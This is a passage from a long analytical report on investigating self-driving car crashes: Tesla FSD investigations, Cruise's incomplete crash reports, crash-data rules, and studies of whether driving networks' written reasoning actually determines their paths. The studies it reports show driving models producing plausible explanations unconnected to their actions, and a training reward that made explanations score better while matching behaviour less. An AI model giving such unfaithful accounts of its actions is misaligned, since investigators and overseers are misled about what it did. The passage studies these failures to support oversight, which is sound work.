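| 1 | 22 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 19 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 14 |

The total fell by 36 percent, and each round created more new failures than the one before. Ma and colleagues report that the method corrects 62.5 percent of failures, which is hard to reconcile with their own counts. In the last round, 10 of the 16 failures (62.5 percent) remained, so they may have reported the share that the method didn't correct. They also claim a 27 percent drop in collisions for a network belonging to Li Auto, the Chinese carmaker that took part in the study. Their results for that network don't include a collision rate, but its average distance from the recorded path fell by 27 percent.

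nuScenes was also not a hard test, since nearly three-quarters of it is driving straight ahead. The results support the modest claim that adding well-chosen data can remove failures whose cause nobody has found, but may introduce others. Engineers have no rule to inspect that would tell them where to look for the new failures.

### What investigators have established about Tesla

Federal investigators have traced faults in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) no further than the component level. FSD as sold to owners is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. The investigations cover every version of FSD, including those from before Tesla switched to an end-to-end design. Some of the crashes may therefore have happened under modular software, so investigators need to know which version was running in each crash before they can draw conclusions about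 end-to-end driving.

Investigators often first need to establish whether the software or the driver was in control, and simple records can settle that. In Texas, a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, another Tesla driver-assistance feature. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed stretch of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) notes that investigators had not confirmed this, but that the car's logs could confirm it.

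NHTSA's most specific findings concern crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that impair cameras. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began removing radar from its system in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras could not see well enough. NHTSA examined nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

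These findings concern two components, the visibility monitor and vehicle detection. Investigators could assess the monitor from its alerts and their timing, without looking inside the driving network. But "lost track of" and "never detected" describe different faults. If the network lost track of a vehicle, engineers would examine how it handles objects that fade from view, whereas if it never detected the vehicle, they would start with the camera images. The published summary doesn't separate the crashes by fault.

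Tesla began developing an improved monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the update or on which cars. In its summary of the investigation's first stage, the agency also records the company's claim that direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on Tesla's cameras.

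In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis that covers about 3.2 million cars and six more incidents. In July, it sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one of the request's 24 parts, NHTSA asks for an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", as Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) reports. If the decision to remove radar was the cause, engineers can't establish that from the network's weights or, at least for cars without radar, by replaying the crashes. They can blank out a sensor in a recording, but they can't recover readings from a sensor the car didn't have. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to finish answering eight of the questions.

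*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) describes a separate investigation into cars that broke traffic laws, which had not yet traced the violations to a component. NHTSA had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most concerned cars that ran red lights or entered opposing lanes. Six of the crashes followed a red-light violation, and at least some of those cars had first come to a complete stop. The stops suggest that the software had responded to the light or the junction before it drove on, but they don't show what changed.

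Several of the incidents took place at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. As with the two Waymos that hit the same pickup, the repetition points to a systematic fault. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action there, but doesn't say what the action was. A corrected map entry would suggest that the map was at fault. If Tesla instead retrained the network on recordings from Joppa, that would suggest the network had learned the intersection badly and might still mishandle similar ones.

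For Tesla's robotaxis, which drive without relying on a person in the car, official documents establish even less about causes. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), that alleges speeding by a fleet of about 1,000 cars. The petition lists four incidents and no crashes, and the agency still had to decide whether to investigate. Another inquiry, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), concerns how Tesla certified that a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals meets federal safety standards. Outsiders can't fill the gap, because Tesla's 2025 answers about its Austin robotaxis are confidential, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025). Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) describes redactions in federal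 records of three more fatal crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly engaged.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for much more detail than it has published. In the traffic-law case, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) requires, for each crash, a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla has to state how FSD perceived and classified each traffic signal, sign and lane marking, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. NHTSA also asks for the causes and the "failure mechanism(s)", which could include failures within the network itself.

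Those questions fit a modular system well, because each answer would come from a different entry in the interface log. If one network drives the car, Tesla may have to decode the signal's color from inside that network, or take it from whatever software draws the driver's display. That software could show a red light correctly even if the driving network had responded to something else.

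## Do decoded outputs and written reasoning show what a driving network acted on?

A decoded object list or a written reason shows what a driving network acted on only if the car's path depended on it. When critics call end-to-end networks opaque, developers often point to outputs such as a list of objects, a map, a picture of the network's attention or a sentence like "slowing for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Each of these can be accurate without having affected the driving. In most of the networks researchers have tested, the content of the written reasons had only a weak effect on the path.

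### How an accurate output can go unused

A network may decode an object list in one head and plan the path in another that never receives the list. PARA-Drive, the parallel system, is an extreme case. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reports that PARA-Drive uses its perception and prediction modules during training and keeps only the planning module for driving. After a crash, engineers could run the discarded modules on the recording and get an object list that the car never produced while driving.

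Written reasons have a different weakness, which is that the driving path may not depend on them. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and text, then produces a written reason followed by a driving path. The part of the network that generates the path usually also receives the images and the car's recent motion, and may need nothing else. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) sets a strict standard for calling such text faithful. If engineers overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the images must have no other route through the network that could restore the original path.

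Unfaithful reasoning can also come from the training text. Developers often have a general-purpose AI model write the many example explanations they need while it can see the path the human driver went on to take. In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026), human raters found such explanations less faithful to the causes in the scene than explanations written by reasoning forward from the scene, and found serious fabrications in them much more often. A network trained on after-the-fact justifications may learn to produce them.

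### Changing the text, then the scene

Engineers can test whether a written reason determined a car's path by changing the reason. Suppose the network output "stop for the pedestrian" and the car stopped. Engineers keep the recorded images, replace the sentence with "the crosswalk is clear, continue" and rerun only the part of the network that generates the path. If the new path still has the car stopping, the sentence did not determine the path.

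Suppose a driving network stops the car and writes that it is stopping for a pedestrian. Investigators can erase the pedestrian from the images and rerun the whole network. If the sentence and the stop both disappear, the pedestrian influenced both. If the sentence changes but the car still stops, something else in the scene, perhaps a red light, was enough to stop it, and the original sentence was at best incomplete.

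If inserting a false sentence doesn't change the car's path, that doesn't prove a true sentence would have had no influence. The false sentence contradicts the images, and a network is safer if it gives its cameras more weight. Engineers can partly address this by correcting the text instead. *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a study of language models, corrects a model's wrong intermediate result and checks whether the final answer changes to match. After a crash in which the text never mentioned the pedestrian, engineers could insert "stop for the pedestrian" and see whether the car would have stopped. This sentence agrees with the images, so the network wouldn't have the same reason to ignore it.

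### What happened when researchers changed the text

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving networks on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a large set of real drives. Each sample had camera images, a text description of the car's motion and route, and a written explanation. The full network scored 92.6 out of 100 on three-second plans. A version that wrote no reasons also scored 92.6, and a version with neither reasons nor images scored 92.9. Removing only the description of motion and route lowered the score to 54.6.

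They also edited the text while the full network was running, replacing the stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene. The score fell only from 92.6 to 92.4. In another test they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every output they inspected from their strongest reasoning model, the text still gave correct reasoning for the original maneuver, while the path followed the false motion history.

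The networks may have looked worse than they needed to for two reasons. GPT-4.1 wrote the training explanations with the driver's future path in view, which raters marked down in the other study. Also, most cars keep moving in roughly the same way over three seconds, so a network can score well by extending its current motion. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a similar earlier result, in which removing the perception input from planners tested on nuScenes left their usual scores almost unchanged. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the planner was using the scene.

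Song and colleagues' results also show why a picture of a network's attention, the weighting it uses to combine its inputs, is a poor substitute for the test. While producing the path, the final layer of their network gave 19 percent of its attention to the written reasons, 27 percent to the text on motion and route, and less than 2 percent to the images. Despite the 19 percent share, replacing the decision in the text had almost no effect on the score.

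In a more direct study, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested models that other groups had built and released. These were AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo. Using 799 scenes from one dataset and 349 driving events from another, they edited each model's own text and measured how far the path moved, on average, from the original. They subtracted the shift caused by a harmless paraphrase, because any rewording can move the path slightly, and compared the result with the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

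The table gives results for the 349 events. Each percentage is one of the researchers' average shifts divided by the shift for blanked cameras. The last column covers only scenes in which the unedited text committed the car to moving left or right.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision from another scene | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 4% | 66 of 74 |
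| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 2% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 1% | 19% | 14% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path changed more when the text was removed than when it was wrong. The network apparently needed some text before the path but made limited use of the text's content. ORION, tested on the other dataset, behaved similarly, and rewriting its decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 showed nearly the reverse pattern. Rewriting its written decision moved its path by 0.64 meters on average, while blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 meters. Deleting the text made no more difference than paraphrasing it. A false sentence could therefore shift the path somewhat, but in ordinary driving the text seems to have added little to what the images already supplied.

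The last column shows that agreement between text and path is separate from the text's influence on the path. AutoVLA's text and path agreed in about nine scenes out of ten, although the content of its text had less influence than in Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5's path followed the stated direction less than half the time. Some of those contradictions may come from how the researchers measured direction. They used the side on which the path ended, and a car that edges right within a lane that bends left ends up to the left. But bends should largely cancel out over 155 scenes, and the median endpoints for "left" and "right" were only a centimeter apart.

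Manalu and colleagues also used software to erase the object that each model's text had named, checked the edited images by hand and reran the models. The new text never described the erased object as present, but the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for a vehicle entering from the right, while the path stayed about the same.

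In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test of Alpamayo-1.5. They replaced the model's text with five conflicting instructions, including emergency braking and turns in both directions, and the path did not change. They tested only one scene, from nuScenes, in which the car was accelerating through a green light, whereas Manalu and colleagues used Nvidia's own recordings, the format the model was built for. Both results could be right if the 0.64-meter average came from a minority of scenes in which the text moved the path a long way.

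The main experiment compared 13 models on 7,285 questions about why a car acts as it does. Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with path-planning accuracy (−0.1), so a model's sensible answers about a scene are poor evidence that it will drive well. Because the experiment compared different models, it doesn't show whether the text influences the path within any one of them.

### What Nvidia's agreement score measures

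Nvidia designed Alpamayo to connect its written reasoning to its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language network that writes a "Chain of Causation", a short text linking a driving decision to its causes. A separate decoder then turns random numbers, step by step, into a path covering about six seconds. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the decoder has access to the network's stored values for the images, the car's recent motion and the text. The design therefore does not force the path to depend on the text.

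Nvidia instead rewarded agreement during training. A program translates the path into simple maneuvers, such as braking or steering left, and works out the intended behavior from the text. If they match in both speed and steering, the score is 1. If they differ, or the program can't interpret the text, the score is 0. A separate reward came from another AI model, which graded from 0 to 5 how closely the text matched a reference explanation. Nvidia tested the combinations on a small version of the model:

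| Training | Grade for the text | Agreement with the path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for the text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus rewards for the text and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |
| Plus rewards for the text, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m |

When training rewarded only the text, the explanations got higher scores from the grader but matched the path less often. An investigator therefore can't assume that the car followed the reasoning in a log just because it is well argued.

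An agreement score of 0.85 still doesn't show that the text caused the path, because the images can produce both without either influencing the other. The score also covers only the maneuver, not the reason for it. If the car brakes for a red light and the text attributes the braking to a pedestrian, the score is 1, but an investigator who believed the text would look for the wrong cause.

Training with rewards may nevertheless have strengthened the causal link between the written decision and the path. The Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture and was trained further with rewards. Replacing the model's decision with one from another scene moved R1's path 2 percent as far as blanking the cameras did, and 1.5's path 14 percent as far. This compares only two models, though, and their training may have differed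 in other ways.

Rewarding text for fitting the path may also have weakened the model's reasoning. Alpamayo-1.5 answered only 36.9 percent of Chembu and colleagues' questions correctly, below the 45.8 percent expected from guessing, while the general-purpose model they paired with it scored 70.6 percent. They suspect the reward discouraged reasoning that departs from normal driving, but they base this on three models and did not retrain any of them to check. They also marked answers wrong when their program couldn't interpret them, which may have lowered Alpamayo-1.5's score.

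Reasoning seems to have improved Alpamayo-R1's driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, it left the road 11 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a version that produced only paths. But learning to write reasons may have improved the features that both text and path depend on, in which case the text could have helped only during training. Rerunning the 75 scenes with the text deleted would help show whether the text affects the path during driving.

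A car could also compare its text and path while driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes such a monitor and notes that developers mostly use written reasoning to improve the path, without checking on the road whether the reasoning is reliable. A logged disagreement would be more useful to crash investigators than a logged agreement, because agreement leaves open whether the text mattered, while disagreement shows that the text can't fully explain why the car moved as it did.

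### Changing a forecast inside the network

The test has to be done differently on staged networks such as UniAD because their stages pass on learned features, not the readable entries in the log. Editing a decoded forecast would change only the log, so engineers have to edit the features it was decoded from.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an experiment on three driving models, one trained by reinforcement learning and two by imitation. The researchers used probes on each network's activations to decode where a nearby vehicle is heading. They then shifted the activations so that the other vehicle's decoded path overlapped with the car's own, or so that a wrong forecast became correct. The car's plan changed in about three in five cases for each model (36 of 59, 37 of 58 and 40 of 64).

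This is much better evidence than a decoded forecast alone, because the plan often changed when the researchers altered the forecast. But they also used a probe to decode the plan, so the result concerns the plan inside the network, not the path it sent to the controls. It would also help to know how often the plan changes after an arbitrary shift of the same size. In the two-fifths of cases where the plan didn't change, the planner may have ignored the forecast, or the altered forecast may not have required a new plan. These averages can't show what happened in a particular crash. For that, investigators would have to alter the forecast for the vehicle the car hit, using the network that was driving.

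### Why a modular system's object list is better evidence

In a strictly modular system, the planner's only information about nearby road users is the logged object list. If engineers move a cyclist in the list and rerun the planner, any change in the path comes from that edit. Wang and colleagues relied on this when they corrected one module's output at a time. The list is stronger evidence than a readable output alone because the planner depends on it. An end-to-end network can print a list that looks identical, but its path may not depend on that list.

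A planner made of written rules can record its own decision. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026), such a planner outputs the path together with the constraints in force, the candidate paths, the safety checks and the scores. The same computation produces the record and chooses the path, so the record can't be a later rationalization. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* turns these records into text and trains a VLA on them. The VLA's own text doesn't automatically have the same guarantee, because the VLA could learn to write the planner's reasons while choosing its path on some other basis. To check, engineers would still have to edit the VLA's text and see whether its path changed.

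Even a modular planner may not use all of its input. Cruise's written collision rule, for example, gave the same result for a "pedestrian" label as for no label. If the planner is a neural network, engineers have to change the label and the position separately, rerunning the planner each time, to see which affects its output.

The advantage shrinks when the planner receives learned features as well as the list. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) contrasts the compact, predefined interfaces of traditional systems with the detailed features that many newer planners receive. Suppose a car traveling at 12 meters a second approaches a cyclist, and its planner receives both the list and the features. Engineers can delete the cyclist from the list by hand, but to remove her from the features they can erase her from the images and recompute the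 features. The speeds in the table are invented.

| Cyclist in the object list | Cyclist in the learned features | Planned speed two seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 m/s |
| No | Yes | 5 m/s |
| Yes | No | 11 m/s |
| No | No | 12 m/s |

Here the list was accurate, but the planner relied mostly on the features. Removing the cyclist from the list raised the planned speed by 1 meter a second, and removing her from the features raised it by 7. Suppose the car hits her, and the log shows that she was missing from the list. In a strictly modular system, that would explain why the planner didn't brake. But this planner would normally have braked even with her missing from the list, so the missing entry is at most a small part of the explanation.

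Giving the planner fewer features could make this test easier without necessarily making the car drive worse. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning* found that planners could make good use of an all-around view if engineers limited how much information the features carried. Investigators would then have less information to check, although they still couldn't read the features directly.

Waymo's model outputs a list of objects, which the company uses to check the planned path, while the parts of the model pass learned features to each other. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, that might explain why the checker accepted a dangerous path without showing why the driving network proposed it.

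### What an incomplete explanation is worth

A written reason can be useful to an investigator even if the network did not act on it. Suppose the log contains "yield to the pedestrian crossing from the left" two seconds before impact, but the path continues straight ahead. The sentence is good evidence that the cameras captured her and that part of the network detected her. Investigators could then focus less on a dirty lens or poor lighting and more on how the network formed the path. Manalu and colleagues' erasure test offers some support for using the text this way, since none of the models kept citing an object after it was erased from the images.

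A pedestrian's absence from the text is weaker evidence. Alpamayo-R1's training explanations include only the factors that directly influenced the driving decision, so the model learned to omit other factors. If its explanation mentions a traffic light but no pedestrian, the network may have missed her, or it may have detected her and treated her as irrelevant. Engineers can use a probe to check whether the network's activations represent her, or erase her from the images and see whether the path changes.

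The car's written reasoning can also help engineers decide which experiment to run first. A busy junction may contain 30 road users, signs and signals, and erasing each one cleanly from several cameras' footage takes time. It makes sense to start with the object the text names, because the result will either confirm a cause or rule out the recorded explanation.

A true reason may also be incomplete. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian, but too gently, and hits her. The log contains "slowing for the pedestrian", and when engineers erase her from the recording, the car no longer brakes. The logged reason explains why the car slowed, but not why it slowed too little to avoid her. If engineers instead erase a truck that was following close behind, and the car brakes hard, the truck was a cause that the log left out.

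## Who holds the logs, and what must be recorded?

The company that built or runs a self-driving car usually holds its logs, and often only that company has the software to read them. US federal rules require companies to report serious crashes, but they don't require cars to record object labels or predicted paths, which the NTSB needed to trace the Tempe crash. How much investigators can learn therefore depends on what the company chose to record and how much of it they receive, as well as on the software's design.

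### Uber, Cruise and Tesla

Uber's cooperation gave the NTSB an unusually full record. The company handed over data from the automated driving system (ADS) and from a separate fleet-monitoring system with three cameras. The data began with the pre-trip preparations at Uber's terminal. Investigators built their own timeline from the sensor output. Uber had also designed the ADS so that a problem with data recording could make it disengage suddenly and hand control to the operator, which made the car less likely to keep driving itself without a log.

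Cruise controlled the evidence of the 2023 dragging almost from the start. San Francisco police let the company take the robotaxi back that night instead of impounding it. In exchange, they received a copy of the 14-second video, which ended before the car dragged the woman. According to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise filed, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. The staff giving the briefings planned to play the full 45-second video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves.

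The plan failed at NHTSA. The connection was poor, and the engineer showing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never resumed it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about two and a half hours later, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) waited ten days for its copy. All but one of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting said they had shown the full video there. The other agreed with the DMV that they had not, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24.

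Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A paralegal who didn't know about it drafted the first report, which Cruise filed the afternoon after the crash, although the instructions asked for details from before, during and after the crash. In the ten-day report, Cruise stated that there were no updates. Cruise described the dragging in a third report on November 3, after its parent company, General Motors, had pressed for a fuller account.

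Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgment, and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. In November 2024, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Exponent traced the crash in detail with access to the company's documents, staff and data viewer. The evidence existed throughout, but the agencies did not have a plain account of it in the first days.

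In 2019, a Tesla with Autopilot engaged ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV. Tesla said for years that it could not find key data from the crash. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that a hacker working with the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Tesla had recovered the data from the car's computer, and that the car had sent a copy to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. In August 2025, a jury found the company 33 percent responsible, and its share of the damages came to about $243 million.

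The Benavides case weakens the claim that only the manufacturer can read a car's data. But the plaintiffs needed a lawsuit, a specialist with rare skills and several years to read it, and they could succeed only because somebody had preserved the car's computer.

### The party system

The NTSB investigates with the help of "parties", companies and agencies that are connected with the crash and can supply technical staff. In the Tempe investigation, according to the NTSB, the parties were Uber's self-driving unit, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Parties help to gather and check facts and may propose findings, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board members vote on it.

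The NTSB can subpoena records and testimony, and it can inspect and test a vehicle. NHTSA, but not the NTSB, can order a recall or fine a company for a defective design. NHTSA can also compel companies to answer specific questions. The NTSB can remove a party from an investigation for breaking its rules. It removed Tesla in 2018 after the company published its own account of data from a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, during the investigation. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw.

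The NTSB's party system relies on a company's engineers to explain its data, even when the company faces lawsuits and has an interest in how investigators read that data. In its 2017 report on a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, the NTSB noted that it had depended on Tesla to convert the recorded data into usable units with the company's own software. The NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation define the data that investigators need to understand automated control systems after a crash.

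Supporters of the system can reply that nobody else knows what the data mean, which is true for some fields. For example, an outsider reading "other" in Uber's log would not know that the software assumed such objects would stay still.

The NTSB listed failings by Uber and Arizona among the contributing factors, even though both were parties to the investigation. It could check the car's motion against Volvo's records, but it had no second source for the labels that the perception system assigned, so it had to rely largely on Uber's data and explanations for those. The NTSB could have reduced that dependence by having an independent laboratory run the recorded software.

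Federal rules require a manufacturer that fits an event data recorder to make sure that a tool for reading it is commercially available, so police and private crash experts can download the data without the manufacturer's help. A 2015 federal law also makes the recorder's data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Neither rule covers the much fuller logs of an ADS. Extending the ownership rule to those logs would change little for robotaxis, because the company that runs the car usually owns it too.

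### What US rules require

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is the main federal rule on reporting crashes of automated cars. It applies if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A company has five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag, struck a pedestrian or other person outside a car, or left a vehicle needing a tow. It must file monthly reports of most other ADS crashes that damaged property. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed together, but for these it does not require monthly reports or count the need for a tow as a reason to report. Companies that fail to report fully and truthfully risk civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

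The reports cover the vehicle, the incident, the scene, the crash and its aftermath, followed by a written narrative. National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024) gives this grouping for an earlier version of the order. The reports have no fields for object labels, predicted paths or network weights. Companies must state whether data are available, but the order doesn't specify what the car must record. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) explains that NHTSA can use the answer to decide what to request next, such as data from the event data recorder.

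The reports help NHTSA choose which crashes to investigate further. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) projects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year and estimates that an analyst can review most reports in about 15 minutes. Fifteen minutes may be enough to spot a serious crash, but the analyst depends heavily on the company's narrative. An analyst with only Cruise's first two reports would have had no reason to ask what the car did after it stopped.

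The current order gives companies five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one in the previous version. Companies had argued that the one-day deadline made errors more likely, and NHTSA found that its own follow-up often began several days later anyway. The Cruise case only partly supports the change. The paralegal who wrote the first report lacked information that many colleagues already had, but a week later, after asking for updates, he still hadn't learned of the dragging.

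A company may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the car was operating in conditions its developer had designed it for, and the narrative. NHTSA tells companies to mark only the words that need protection, and it may reject a request. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objects that confidentiality deprives researchers and the public of an important source on how a crash happened. NHTSA still receives the full text, so redactions like those Hill and Parkinson found in Tesla's crash records limit outside researchers more than the agency. After considering 14 sets of comments in 2026, NHTSA left the order unchanged.

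The version field may also not identify the exact software build in the car, because the order accepts a trade name or other designator. NHTSA acknowledges that, under earlier versions of the order, companies misreported the type of system, labeling driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

California goes further on recording. Its Vehicle Code requires companies that put autonomous cars into public use, beyond testing, to certify that each car has a separate mechanism for storing sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The company must keep the data for three years. California was less thorough about collecting accounts of crashes. In 2023, the DMV's collision form included a written description, but Cruise understood the form to apply only to cars with a testing permit. Cruise did not file it for the dragging because that robotaxi had a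 deployment permit.

The federal government has discussed broader requirements. On June 26, 2026, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary safety and transparency program for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later it announced work on a national performance standard and invited comments on new guidance, including what should happen after a crash. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) also reports that the transportation secretary had asked Congress for national data-sharing initiatives. The standard, the guidance or the data-sharing initiatives could eventually lead to a rule on ADS logs.

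### What other countries require

UN Regulation 157, which many countries use to approve cars that keep their lane automatically on highways, requires a data storage system for automated driving. It records events such as when the automation switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, when an emergency maneuver began and ended, and when the car detected a collision. Each entry has a date, a time and, where relevant, a reason, such as the driver turning the wheel. Investigators must also be able to identify the software that was present, but the software identification number has to change only when an update matters for the car's legal approval.

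China's mandatory standard GB 44497-2024 began to apply to newly approved types of automated car in January 2026. It requires records of basic information about the vehicle and its recorder, the car's motion, the operation of the ADS, the driving environment, and the driver's actions and condition. Because they include the environment, these records are closer to an object list than those required by the UN rule, which cover what the system did but not the road around it.

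Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals mainly with who may investigate. It creates statutory inspectors who can enter premises, seize evidence and require people to provide information. Like the NTSB, they look for ways to reduce future harm and do not assign blame. The act doesn't list the fields that cars must record, but it allows ministers to set rules on the data that companies must collect and share. The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027. If it does, an inspector could obtain everything a company has, but not an object label that the car never saved.

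### The Tempe crash with a minimum record

The table shows what the NTSB would have learned if it had received only the data that each rule requires. The comparison is hypothetical because several of the rules did not exist in 2018 and the UN regulation does not cover city streets. The table omits China's standard because what the NTSB would have learned under it depends on how much detail the recorder keeps about each object.

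| Rule | Main contents | Software version | Labels and predicted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash-reporting order | Crash details and the company's narrative | A name, possibly confidential | No |
| US event data recorder rule | Speed, braking, seat belts and air bags | No | No |
| California's recording law | At least 30 seconds of sensor data | No | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Times of events such as takeovers and collisions | Yes | No |

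None of the four requires the company to keep the network's weights.

The NTSB would have learned from a federal crash report that an SUV under ADS control had killed a pedestrian, but anything about the software would have come from Uber's narrative in that report. An event data recorder would have shown little more than the SUV slowing slightly for its turn. The NTSB would not have learned from either record which component failed.

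The UN event log would have contained no entry for the start of an emergency maneuver, so investigators would have known that the software never began one. That would have pointed them to the software rather than the brakes, but the fault could still have been in perception, prediction or planning.

Under UN Regulation 157, the times in that log need only be recorded to the whole second, with an accuracy of one second either way. In Tempe, the alert and the operator's takeover both came in the last fifth of a second before impact. The log would have preserved the order of these events, but not the intervals between them. A reader would have seen that the operator took control before the crash, but not that she did so only a fiftieth of a second before it. This matters if a company argues that the human was driving at the moment of impact.

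The 30 seconds of sensor data that California requires would have covered all 5.6 seconds in which Elaine Herzberg was detectable. Investigators could have found her in the lidar data and established that the sensors had worked, but not whether the software mislabeled her, predicted her path wrongly or ignored her. If Uber had also kept the exact software, investigators could have rerun it on the recording and recovered most of the missing labels and predicted paths. Of the four minimum records, this one could support the deepest investigation, as long as the company cooperates or a regulator makes it hand over the software.

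Because the NTSB had both Uber's log and its description of the software, it could identify particular rules as well as the faulty component. The log alone would probably have shown that prediction went wrong after the labels changed, but it would not have shown that Uber had written a rule to discard an object's earlier positions.

### Recording more

Storage is a weak argument against requiring such a log. Suppose a car tracks 100 objects and logs each one ten times a second, using 300 bytes per entry for its label, position, speed and one predicted path. The log would take up 300 kilobytes a second, or 9 megabytes for 30 seconds, about as much as a few phone photographs. Logging several predicted paths for each object would multiply the total, but it would still be small compared with the camera and lidar data that California already requires.

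The car can also log a hash of its software and network weights instead of storing the weights after every crash. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. A 32-byte hash is enough to identify the exact software and weights, and the company can keep the full files in an archive. This would be especially useful during updates. Waymo took nearly two weeks to install its first school-bus fix across the fleet, so two of its cars could have behaved differently on the same day. The rule would also have to set how long companies keep old versions, since a hash is little use once the matching file is gone.

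Companies can reasonably object that detailed logs reveal trade secrets to competitors, but cars can record the data without companies publishing it. The crash-reporting order already allows narratives to be reported without being made public, and the NTSB has procedures for protecting trade secrets. A harder problem is that a regulator with full access may publish too little for other companies to learn from the crash. A short summary like the NTSB's table of label changes for Tempe, which had only about a dozen entries, would reveal much less about a company's software than its code would.

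A list of required fields could also favor one kind of software. A modular system normally produces object labels and predicted paths, but a car driven by a single network may have neither. If the law required an object list from every car, a developer could add one that played no part in the driving. For a car driven by a single network, the law could instead require the sensor data, each planned path, the exact software and weights, and access to a computer that runs the network as the car did.
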